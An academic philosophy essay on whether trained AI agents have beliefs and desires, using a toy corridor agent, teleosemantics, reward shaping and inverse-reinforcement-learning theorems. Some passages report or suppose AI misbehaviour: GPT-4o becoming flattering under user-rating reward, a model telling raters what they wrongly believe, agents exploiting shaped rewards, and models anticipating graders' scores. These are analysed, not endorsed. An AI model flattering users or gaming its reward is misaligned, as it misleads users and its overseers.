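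Papineau imagines a woman who keeps going back to one spot in a park and isn't sure whether she goes for the flowers or the quiet. Her thoughts and behaviour may not settle the matter, but on this theory she wants whichever effect of her earlier visits kept the desire going. By the same reasoning, the corridor agent wants the coin, since training reinforced going through the green door only because a coin was on the other side. However, Papineau also says that animals that rely entirely on reinforcement come to want the means for its own sake, because they can't work out what it leads to. That describes the corridor agent too, which suggests that it wants the green door.

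*Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that many learning processes are not forms of selection. Reinforcement learning is one of the better candidates for a form of selection, since the agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that are rewarded.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, avoids this doubt by treating learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. An outcome that a system reliably brings about is its task if achieving that outcome has directly helped to establish or preserve the behaviour that produces it. When a macaque reaches for a grape, both moving its arm and getting the grape help to explain why it reaches that way again, but only getting the grape does so directly. Shea also separates the outcome from the feedback. A rat in a tank learns to swim to a hidden platform because staying in the water is unpleasant, but its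 task is to reach the platform.

The reward would similarly make it the corridor agent's task to fetch the coin, or at least something of a coin's weight. This doesn't require the agent to desire reward. Shea offers the theory for states simpler than beliefs and desires, so it suits M better than it would suit a person's opinions.

### Which kinds of training produce goals

In 2022 Butlin argued that only some trained networks have goals, even if feedback can give a system a task. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, although it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

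Butlin traces the difference to the feedback. AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the right answer for each input and the network's own answers don't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the system faces next, so training can favour an action that brings no reward itself but makes a later reward possible. Butlin holds that a system has a goal only if its learning was sensitive to these later effects. The parts of AlexNet have functions, as a heart does, but the network as a whole has no goal.

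The plain corridor agent is a borderline case by this standard. Butlin excludes programs that learn which of several levers gives the most reward, since pulling a lever doesn't change the program's next situation. The corridor agent is much like these programs if the trial ends after a single choice, but it has a goal if it has to learn a series of steps, each of which makes the next possible.

Butlin thinks a system still has its goal after engineers stop the training, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. A goal in his sense is a standard that the system's history makes applicable to its behaviour, not something the system has in mind. His argument therefore supports the claim about function but leaves open what the system desires. Systems that search ahead using a model of their surroundings come closer to ordinary agency, and Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement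 learning and artificial agency* that they can act for reasons.

Predicting the next word is close to supervised learning, since the model's guesses don't change what it reads next. On Butlin's account, a language model gets no goals from this stage of training, though it could get some from reward later. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams 2025) applies Shea's theory to the two stages. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", because its task is to produce likely continuations. If developers have also trained it on people's judgements of how helpful and honest its answers are, the same answer is a failure. Williams argues that this further training made bad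 answers less likely because of what they meant.

This is open to doubt, because a rater who hadn't heard about the move would approve of "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków". The raters' approval strengthened the model's habits, and truth mattered only as far as the raters could recognise it. Williams could answer that raters approved true answers often enough for truth to explain why the habit of answering correctly survived, just as nourishment explains why frogs snap at small dark things. But a model would get full marks even if it told raters only what they wrongly believed, while a frog that caught only pellets would starve.

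Rewards can even favour a state because it is active when its content is false. Papineau considers a soldier who believes he won't be hurt. Evolution may have favoured this belief in dangerous situations because it stops soldiers from running away. Papineau replies that only a belief's normal job, which is to help satisfy the believer's desires, fixes its truth condition. The soldier wants above all to stay unhurt, and the belief helps satisfy that desire only if it is true. A chatbot that got more reward for sounding certain might likewise have a state that means "I have checked this" and is often active when it hasn't checked. But Papineau's reply works for the chatbot only if it has desires that differ from what it was rewarded for.

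A model's overall task also doesn't settle the content of every state inside it. Williams points out that a model that only predicts text might still represent real geography. For example, it might start from the true capital when imitating a writer who gets capitals wrong. Williams proposes adjusting a network's internal map of places to fit either the real world or the statistics of words more closely, and seeing which change improves performance more. In a 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues pushed two models' activity away from cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the cities' countries. But the experimenters didn't try fitting the activity to word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

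### When learning stops

In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state's content is what it indicated while the agent was learning to use it, so that mistakes become possible only afterwards. Jerry Fodor objected that any end to this learning period is arbitrary, since there is no clear point at which a child stops learning the word "cow" and starts simply using it. He added that we have to consider what would have happened in other circumstances during that period, as well as what did happen. If a horse on a dark night would have made the child think "cow" even then, the thought never indicated cows alone.

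Network training has an end date that an engineer can look up in a log, but the date may not matter to anything else. Suppose the corridor agent's designers had planned to start moving the coin after 10,000 trips, but ran out of money at that point. It would be odd if what M means depended on their funding.

Shea's theory doesn't need a period without mistakes, so the objection is less serious for it than for theories that do. Every contribution from feedback helps to fix what the task is, however recent it is, and a system can fail at a task while learning it. If the coin was missing on trip 500, the agent failed on that trip, and going left earned it no reward. The end of training is just the time of the last contribution. Fodor's point about what would have happened is harder to answer. Washers would have earned the agent reward in training, though none ever did, and a theory based on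 actual rewards has to explain why those possible rewards don't matter.

Freezing the weights undermines Dretske's solution to the problem about the bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Loewer that by the time a creature dies and stops learning, it has a complete list of cues for each thing it detects. Its state could then indicate only that one of these cues is present, rather than the thing itself. A frozen network reaches this point when it is released. Dretske could appeal to the cues the network would learn if training resumed, which is at least a real possibility. But Loewer was unsure whether merely possible learning can solve the problem.

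### Two identical networks

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of a human being, "Swampman", who would give thoughtful answers to questions. *What really lives in the swamp?* sets out the usual argument that, because Swampman has representations but no history of selection, representation can't require such a history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises the same issue about AI systems, which didn't evolve.

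The corridor agent provides a less fantastic version, because its response to M depends on a single weight. Suppose training raises that weight to 3. A programmer who knows nothing about coins builds a second network of the same design and picks its weight at random from the whole numbers between −5 and 5. There is a one in eleven chance that it will also be 3. The two networks then behave alike in every corridor, but on a history-based theory M means that a coin is on the left in the trained network and means nothing in the other. (A copy of the trained network's file is different, because the training explains why the copy has the weight it has.)

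A third network could get the same weight by imitation. Butlin discusses systems that learn from a record of what a reinforcement learning agent does in each situation. He denies that they are agents, because their learning responds only to whether each output matches the record. If the coin moves behind the red door, the original agent fails by going left, but the imitator succeeds by going left because that is what the original would have done.

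Cao observes that history-based theories fit poorly with scientific practice as well as with intuitions about Swampman. Mini and colleagues, for example, found the cheese channels in the maze network by looking at what activated them and what they affected, without examining the network's past rewards.

Papineau replies that the theory is meant as a discovery about what representation is, not as an analysis of the everyday concept. Such discoveries can overturn some everyday judgements, as when a theory of how molecules are arranged in liquids implies that glass is a liquid. He also notes that physical duplicates can differ in what they think. If Bill and his duplicate Ben each think "I want to be warm", Bill's desire is satisfied only if Bill gets warm. But Papineau concedes that this doesn't make it any more intuitive that a duplicate without a history thinks nothing at all.

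Shea accepts that Swampman's simpler inner states have no content at first but argues that they soon acquire some. If two swamp macaques had just formed, and one reached for any grape it saw while the other reached 15 degrees to the right, then in Shea's view neither would be getting anything right or wrong yet. Once reaching for grapes had fed the first macaque and strengthened its habit, its behaviour would have a task.

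Landau and Keren think this reply may work for language models, since their states could also acquire content through learning. It does work for trained models, but not for the random network, which is frozen and so never learns from its successes. Shea also makes provision for behaviour that keeps a system going, but only in organisms. However long the network fetched coins, M would not come to mean anything. Papineau could say that M gets a purpose if somebody tries out many random networks and keeps this one because it fetches coins. But then M's content would depend on whether anyone threw the others away, which is strange.

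### Past reward and present success

Another, more direct objection is that the trained network's past rewards seem to add nothing to the explanation of its success. The identical networks get the coin on the same trips, and we can explain each result by the weight, M and the position of the coin. If a belief's content is supposed to help explain success, it shouldn't depend on something that makes no difference to success.

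Dretske distinguishes what triggers behaviour from what gave the system the structure that responds to the trigger. Seeing the green door triggers M and the left turn, while past rewards explain why M leads to a left turn. Shea similarly distinguishes how a system gets a result from why it has a mechanism suited to getting it. The trained network has a way of getting coins partly because it got coins in the past, whereas the random network has one by coincidence. Future benefits can't replace past ones in this explanation. As Shea points out, almost any behaviour would be useful in some circumstances, and a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't have caused a present tendency.

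This shows that history explains why the agent tends to go left, but not why it succeeds today. In a reply to critics, Shea gives tasks the different role of picking out which outputs count as successes. Past reward can do that for the corridor agent. On Whyte's principle, though, a desire would have to join with M to cause today's turn, and a reward from last year can't do that.

Papineau's theory respects this requirement, because the desire is a present state and only its satisfaction condition comes from the past. But the corridor agent has no such desire, so anyone who keeps Whyte's principle as it stands should say that M has no content. The alternative is to replace the desire with a task, so that M's content is the condition under which going left accomplishes the task that past rewards set for the agent. M then means that a coin is on the left, and it can be false. This is still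 a success theory, but reward sets the standard for success rather than being something the agent wants.

### After release

What happens to a network after its release affects how far these accounts differ. Suppose the green door is on the left and M is active in each of three cases. In the first, the designers freeze the weights and switch off the scoring program. In the second, they take the coins away and train the agent further with a reward for opening the green door. In the third, training never stops, and the coin is now always behind the red door.

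| After release | Past rewards set the agent's task | The agent now wants reward | The agent now wants the green door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | Coin on the left | Reward on the left (false on every trip) | Green door on the left |
| New reward for the green door | Coin on the left, later green door on the left | Reward on the left | Green door on the left |
| Training continues and the coin moves | Coin on the left, later coin on the right | Reward on the left, later reward on the right | Green door on the left, later red door on the right |

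Someone who thinks the frozen agent still wants reward could say that M means that going left would earn reward if the scoring program were running. M would then often be true. But nothing in the frozen agent refers to the scoring program, so the only reason to mention the program is that it once shaped the agent. That is a reason to accept the claim about function.

A frozen state can keep its content even when it can no longer be corrected. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds 2026) draws this distinction for language models. The text they learn from was shaped by checks that people made, but after training a new fact can't affect what a model writes unless the model has a live source, such as a search tool. On the history-based account, if somebody permanently moves the coin after the corridor agent's release, M keeps its content and is false on every later trip.

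Further training makes it unclear when M's content changes. Under the update rule given earlier, with a learning rate of 0.4, the first ten rewards for opening the green door would raise a weight of 3 to about 3.18. Coins would still account for about 94% of the connection's strength, and the agent would behave almost exactly as before. Fodor's doubt about where learning ends also applies to where one task gives way to another, and a training log would not resolve it. Shea allows that feedback can establish a task to a greater or lesser degree, so a history-based theorist should probably accept that M's content is indefinite for a while. If the agent simply wants reward, this problem does not arise, because M means throughout that reward is on the left.

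Developers do change rewards this way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Suppose earlier training had given the model a state that made it agree with users when they were right, and the new reward then strengthened that state's effect because agreement pleased users. On the history-based account, the state would gradually come to mean that agreement will please the user, even if it still responded to the same inputs.

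Other developers keep training on live feedback. In September 2025 the makers of the code editor Cursor described how they retrain Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They release a version, record which suggestions users accept, train on the record and release another version, several times a day. In the example they gave, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

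0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion whenever p is above 0.25. If its task is to get suggestions accepted, a state that makes it show one means that the user will accept it. That state could be false nearly three times out of four while doing what training shaped it to do. Shea allows for this, because learning can favour frequent false alarms when missing an opportunity is worse than making a mistake. One could also say the state means only that acceptance is more than 25% likely, but then a single rejection wouldn't show that the state was false.

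Live feedback provides the best case for a present desire for reward, because rewards still arrive and change behaviour. But each released version of a model like Tab stays fixed until the next replaces it, so we can attribute the desire only to a larger system that includes the training program and perhaps the engineers who run it.

If the corridor agent keeps learning and the coin moves, reward moves with the coin, so M is false at first whether its content comes from past rewards or from a desire for reward. The two accounts differ if a scoring fault starts to reward the agent for the red door while the coin stays where it was. If the agent wants reward, M is false on the next trip. If past rewards fixed its content, M stays true until the faulty rewards have retrained the agent, because the coin is still on the left. After that, a history-based theorist cannot call the new habit a mistake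 unless the designers' purposes also count. Shea accepts the same consequence for a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical brain stimulation. Getting the stimulation becomes one of the rat's tasks, although it does not help the rat survive.

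## Whether behaviour can separate a false belief from a different desire

When the corridor agent goes through the green door and finds no coin, it may want the coin and have a false belief, or it may want the green door and have made no mistake. If behaviour can't separate these possibilities, we can't determine what M means from any record of what the agent does.

### A hundred runs

Suppose engineers release the agent and record 100 runs. The green door is on the left every time, so M is always active. The coin is behind the green door in 50 runs and behind the red door in the other 50. The agent goes left and through the green door in all 100 runs.

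| What the agent wants | Content of M | Runs in which M is true | Runs in which going left fulfils the desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | Coin on the left | 50 | The same 50 |
| The green door | Green door on the left | 100 | The same 100 |
| The red door | Red door on the left | 0 | 0 |

Whyte's principle requires M to be true in exactly the runs in which going left fulfils the desire. Every row meets this requirement in all 100 runs, including the absurd third row, according to which the agent wants the red door and is wrong about its position every time. Every row must do so, because the principle defines the content of M as the condition under which going left fulfils whatever desire we choose.

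Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 that theories of this kind link content too closely to success for content to explain success. If M is true just when going left succeeds, we seem to learn little from hearing that the agent failed 50 times because M was false. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that content can explain success only if a theory links the two by definition. But even if that is right, it doesn't help us choose a row, since every row allows the same kind of explanation.

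The record rules out an agent that wants the coin and makes only occasional, independent mistakes about where it is. If its information were right nine times in ten, independently on each run, the chance that it would choose the green door in all 50 runs with the coin behind the red one would be 0.1⁵⁰, which is practically zero. So if the agent wants the coin, its mistake must be systematic. It might, for example, judge where the coin is by the colour of the door. An agent with this mistaken belief will choose the green door every time, and so will an agent that wants the green door. When two hypotheses predict the evidence equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probability unchanged. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should still think so, however many runs they observe.

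Giving M a more modest content would avoid the choice, but it wouldn't explain why M responds to one door and not the other. Nanay would limit success semantics to the states that directly trigger and guide actions, which represent the properties an agent needs to carry the action out. M might then mean only that there is a door on the left that the agent can go through, which is true in all 100 runs whatever the agent wants. But the agent could go through the red door just as easily, and M is inactive when the red door is on the left.

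### One policy, many planners

The ambiguity in the corridor is a simple case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI system that tries to infer what a person wants from what she does (inverse reinforcement learning). They describe the person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner-reward pair fits her policy π if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the system knows her whole policy and so can predict everything she will do.

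Every reward function R is compatible with a person's policy π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever R is. So no behaviour can show that a person doesn't want a given thing.

Preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to rule out such a planner, even if it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they show that three unhelpful pairs are among the simplest.

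| Planner | Reward | What it says about the corridor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do whatever it does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It dislikes whatever it does and always picks the worst option |

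Any pair of planner and reward that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Each of these three pairs adds only a few instructions to it. Simplicity also doesn't separate a sensible pair from its reverse. If we reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it back, the program is barely longer, but it now describes someone who wants the opposite of what we thought and mistakenly acts against that desire. The perverse reading of Ramsey's chicken is much like this.

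Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting examples, that a sensible account of a person is considerably more complex than the unhelpful ones. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of their desires and biases would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make many choices about which behaviour to count as bias. Their other results assume a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language that gives any chosen pair a very short description.

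The conjecture matters less for the corridor agent, which has no elaborate biases. "It wants the green door and goes there" and "it wants the coin, thinks the coin is behind the green door and goes there" are both short descriptions, and the first is only slightly shorter. If we prefer the first for that reason, simplicity gives us no reason to reject "it wants to do whatever it does", which is at least as short as either. On that reading, M could never be false.

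Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes knowledge of the policy alone, so it doesn't rule out learning more by looking inside an agent. They also don't conclude that we can't know what other people want. People often agree about each other's motives and mistakes, so they must share assumptions about which desires are likely and how people tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. Without such assumptions, whatever an AI system did to serve someone, some reward function that fits that person's behaviour would make the loss at least half the worst possible.

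### Different rewards, the same best policy

Suppose we assume that an agent makes no mistakes, so that it knows its surroundings and always follows the best policy for its reward. Its behaviour still doesn't show exactly what the reward is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policies are best. An engineer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

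F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

As before, γ is the discount factor, and here it can be 1, so that later reward counts in full. Suppose the corridor agent walks from the entrance to the middle, then to one of the doors, and then through it to the end of the trial. The potentials are 0 at the entrance, 3 in the middle, 6 at the green door, 9 at the red door and 0 at the end. The coin is behind the green door.

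| Step | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance to middle | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle to green door | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Through green door to the end | 1 | −6 | −5 |
| **Whole trip by the green door** | **1** | **0** | **1** |
| Entrance to middle | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle to red door | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Through red door to the end | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| **Whole trip by the red door** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

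The new reward is twice as high for reaching the red door as for reaching the green one, and fetching the coin now carries a penalty of 5. But the agent gains a place's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving, so only the first and last potentials count over a whole trip. These are the same on both routes, so the green door is still worth exactly 1 more than the red.

For the same reason, the agent earns nothing by walking in circles, since a step back from the middle to the entrance loses the 3 that the step forward earned. But if every step towards the doors earned a bonus of 0.1, the agent could collect bonuses indefinitely by pacing up and down, unless each step back lost 0.1. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that don't follow the formula.

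This ambiguity is less serious for success semantics than the one about planners. The two rewards rank whole trips identically, so if the agent wants the highest total, M has the same content under both. The content would differ only if we treated each rewarded step as something the agent wants. We would then have to say that the second agent wants to reach the red door and dislikes getting the coin, although it always goes for the coin.

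*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes every change to a reward that leaves a task's best policies unchanged, and reports that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this works for agents that always act optimally. If we watch such an agent in enough different environments, we can identify its reward except for its scale and zero point. But this may not work if the agent can be mistaken, because we can explain its behaviour in each new environment by another mistake.

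In shaping, a difference in reward can also be replaced by a difference in initial expectation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora 2003) compares two learners that estimate the future reward from each action in each situation. The first receives the extra reward F. The second doesn't, but its initial estimates for each situation are higher by Φ. When the first learner steps from the entrance to the middle, it gets a reward of 3 where it expected 0, and it expects nothing more from the middle, so its error is 3. The second gets no reward for the step, but it expected 0 at the entrance and already expects 3 from the middle, so its error is also 3. Wiewiora proved that if the two learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections throughout. If they also choose actions by comparing their estimates, they have the same probability of taking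 each action next.

If we treat rewards as desires and estimates of reward as beliefs, these learners have different desires and started with different beliefs. But an observer who saw only their behaviour couldn't tell which learner was which, even if she watched them learn from the first step.

### What more desires add

Whyte's principle concerns "any desire", but an agent with one fixed reward provides only one case. In Nanay's terms, we have one equation with two unknowns, the belief and the desire.

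Suppose a corridor agent can take on different goals and has an inner state N. When N is active, the agent goes left if its goal is to fetch the coin, goes right if its goal is to avoid coins, and marks the left-hand door if its goal is to mark the door that hides the coin. These actions have different results, but each succeeds if the coin is on the left, wherever the green door is. So N means that the coin is on the left.

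The agent might also rely on N when its goal is to open the green door. That action succeeds only if the green door is on the left, so the condition that guarantees success for every goal is now that the coin and the green door are both on the left. This is an odd belief, but it reasonably describes an agent that has never learned to tell the two apart.

These results depend on knowing what the goals are. Someone could claim that all of the coin goals are about the green door, so that the agent wants to reach the green door, to keep away from it and to chalk a cross on it. N would then mean that the green door is on the left, and the agent would behave in exactly the same way. Adding goals makes such claims harder to defend. If the agent goes to one door when its goal is to fetch the coin and to another when its goal is to open the green door, the two goals can't both be about the green door.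 But someone could still claim that the agent has the two goals swapped and its beliefs mixed up in the same way. To rule this out, we need to know independently what would fulfil at least some of the goals, as we may if someone wrote them in a prompt.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

We can learn a great deal from an agent's behaviour once we know its goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates an agent's goal, its policy and a world model, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Planning works out the policy from the goal and the model. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from the policy and the model. The paper's theorem covers the remaining case, working out the model from the policy and the goals. Success semantics likewise works out beliefs from actions and desires.

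The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and that its transition probabilities don't change. The agent has at least two actions, can see the current state and doesn't choose at random. It can take on many goals, each of which is a sequence of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

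The proof uses goals that make the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it, and the agent knows this but we don't. We give the agent the goal of pushing the door ten times and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent's first action must show which outcome it is aiming for.

| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r | Better bet |
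|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

An ideal agent changes its bet when r reaches 7. When we see this, we can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten, and longer series of pushes give more precise estimates. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error in our estimate is at most:

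√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the sticky door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but the bound is slightly lower if the agent does so for goals of depth up to 1,001. Agents that can pursue long goals therefore reveal a lot about their surroundings even if they often fail.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

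A second theorem shows that no comparable result holds for agents that don't plan ahead. If every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the first action, an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour revealing limits on any of the probabilities. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. For example, it will push a door rather than pull it whether pushing works 70% of the time and pulling 20%, or pushing works 90% and pulling 10%. The plain corridor agent makes one choice and has at most one goal, so we can't use the theorem to infer what it believes.

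We also can't use the main theorem to tell whether a belief is false, because it assumes that the agent is competent. An agent that succeeds nearly as often as possible at a wide range of goals can't be far wrong about its surroundings, so the model we recover must be close to the truth. Richens and colleagues therefore offer a variant that assumes only that the agent acts nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model. The same procedure then recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. For example, we could give a corridor agent the goal of either finding a coin behind the green door or opening a door that it thinks sticks one time in ten. If it chooses the green door, it should be at least 90% confident, or nearly so, that the coin is there. But this procedure still infers beliefs from desires, so if the agent doesn't really have the goal we gave it, we will recover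 the wrong model.

Leonard Savage had earlier proved a theorem for inferring an agent's beliefs and desires together from its preferences, without knowing either in advance. If the preferences obey certain axioms, there is one set of probabilities and one scale of utilities on which the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The theorem requires a complete ranking of all possible actions and strict rationality, which most current AI systems don't have. Richens and colleagues add that one might be able to fit a set of beliefs and desires even to a policy that acts purely at random, so a good fit doesn't show that an agent has learned anything.

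*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that see only part of their environment. Random choice weakens the result, which now requires δ to be below a half, because an agent that flips a coin to choose between two bets does at least half as well as the best possible agent but reveals nothing about the odds.

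When an agent can't see the whole environment, what the theorem shows about its beliefs depends on what its goals are about. The extended theorem uses goals about the real state of the environment, which an agent may achieve without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only the agent's own observations, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind them. So an agent has to get the odds about coins right if it must bring about real outcomes with coins, but it may not have to if it only needs to produce certain sensor readings. We can therefore use the theorem to attribute beliefs about coins only if we have already assumed desires about coins.

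### If interpretation is the whole story

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if a person has a real reward function that her behaviour fails to reveal. Interpretationists deny that there is any such hidden fact. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Donald Davidson's claim that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. In 1974 David Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean together. The beliefs and desires must fit Karl's behaviour, but Lewis thought the interpreter must also be charitable, which means seeing Karl as believing and wanting roughly what someone with his history ought to.

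Charity and normative assumptions both help us choose among interpretations that fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use normative assumptions to find a reward function that exists independently of them. For an interpretationist, though, to have a desire is just for the best interpretation to include it, and charity helps determine which interpretation is best. The theorem about planners therefore doesn't threaten interpretationism, because it considers only whether a pair fits the behaviour, and interpretationists never held that fit alone makes an interpretation best.

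But charity doesn't settle whether the agent had a false belief or a different desire in the 100 runs. If charity means making as many of the agent's beliefs true as possible, we should say the agent wants the green door, since M is then true in all 100 runs rather than 50. By that standard, however, it would be just as charitable to say the agent wants to do whatever it does. If charity means attributing beliefs that are reasonable given the agent's history, both readings are charitable. The coin was behind the green door throughout training, so an agent that wanted the coin would have had good reason to expect it there.

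An interpretationist can accept that there is no fact about which reading is correct, and so no fact about whether M was false in 50 runs. This isn't a serious problem for such a simple device. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a pure form of the view, on which anything we can suitably interpret as having beliefs has them, from forms that add further conditions. The pure form may imply that thermometers have beliefs. To avoid this, Dennett counts something as a believer only if treating it as one explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. M and the weight that connects it to going left already explain everything the corridor agent does, so by Dennett's standard the agent has no beliefs.

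Chatbots are a more serious test. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge. It may want to tell the truth and have a false belief about the bridge, or it may want to sound right and have a true belief about what sounds right. A chatbot does many more things than the corridor agent, so we can look for the interpretation that makes best sense of them all. For instance, we could tell it, without giving a reason, that a correct answer is wrong. A chatbot that wants to sound right to the user would then have good reason to change its answer, while one that wants to tell the truth would not.

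Our sense of which interpretation is charitable comes from dealing with people. When a person gives the wrong year, we assume she meant to give the right one, because most people who answer such questions do. It's much less clear what a system with a chatbot's history ought to want. Interpreters differ even about people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently. If a person's desires are whatever the best interpretation attributes to her, and what counts as best depends on the interpreter's culture, then what she wants depends on who is interpreting her. Interpretationists could appeal to an ideal interpreter, but they would then have to say what that interpreter assumes about chatbots.

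One could also require more than interpretability. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and robust dispositions to act, and hold that a system with both has beliefs and desires. Requiring both would exclude a system whose behaviour suggests beliefs but which has no internal representations. We still couldn't use this requirement alone to identify which of the chatbot's states is a false belief about the bridge.

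### Making the doors transparent

In the 100 runs, the agent could see nothing that indicated where the coin was. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists accuracy among the marks of belief, meaning that a belief should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs. We have no reason to expect a true belief about the coin while opaque doors hide it, but we would have one if the doors were made of coloured glass.

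Suppose the coin is visible behind the red glass and the agent still chooses the green door. It may not want the coin, or it may not recognise a coin through glass because it has never seen one there. We can test the second possibility with two green doors and a coin behind one. If the agent reliably picks the door with the coin, it can recognise coins and has some preference for them, so when it passes up a coin behind the red door, it must want the green door more. If it shows no preference, we still can't tell whether it fails to recognise coins or doesn't want them.

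A third test works even if the agent is blind to coins. We go back to opaque doors, put nothing behind the green one, and let the agent turn round and try the other door.

| Test | Wants the coin and can recognise it | Wants the coin but can't recognise it through glass | Wants the green door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass doors, coin behind the red one | Red door | Green door | Green door |
| Two green glass doors, coin behind one | Door with the coin | No preference for the coin | No preference for the coin |
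| Opaque doors, nothing behind the green one | Green door, then red | Green door, then red | Green door, then stops |

We could also test whether the agent will make a detour to get information. Suppose that, in further training, the coin is equally often behind each door, and a side window lets the agent see where it is. If the agent wants the coin, looking raises its chance of success from 50% to 100%, so a detour is worthwhile as long as its disutility is less than half the coin's utility to the agent. If the agent wants the green door, it has no reason to look, since it can already see which door is green. This test would not have worked before the further training, because an agent that wanted the coin and was certain it was behind the green door would have had no reason to look either.

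Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to all of these tests. If the agent walks past a visible coin, we can always say that it mistakes the coin for a painting on the glass. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives a reason to reject such explanations. It lists uniformity as another mark of belief, meaning that a belief should show up in different domains. If an agent recognises coins through green glass, we should expect it to recognise them through red glass too. Uniformity is an assumption that behaviour alone doesn't prove, but it is much weaker than assuming that we know what the agent wants.

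We can predict what the plain corridor agent would do because we know what is inside it. If the coin were visible behind the red door, the agent would still go to the green one. If both doors were green, M would be active and the agent would go left wherever the coin was. If it found nothing behind the green door, it would not then search behind the red one, because nothing inside it registers whether it has the coin. If we put it back at the entrance, it would go through the green door again. This behaviour would count against a desire for the coin, whether or not the agent can recognise coins.

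They don't show that the agent wants the green door. To test that, we could block the left-hand side of the corridor and open a longer way round to the same door. M would send the agent straight into the barrier. One could reply that the agent wants the green door and doesn't know about the longer way. But the agent has no inner state that could represent the longer way, so it could never learn about it. The supposed desire would therefore never make the agent do anything that M doesn't already make it do.

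## Whether trained language models pursue reward

Unlike the corridor agent, a language model can represent reward, and some models write down guesses about how a grader will score their work before they start it. Their behaviour rarely shows whether they want reward, because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to do what its developers intended act the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

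### What counts as pursuing reward

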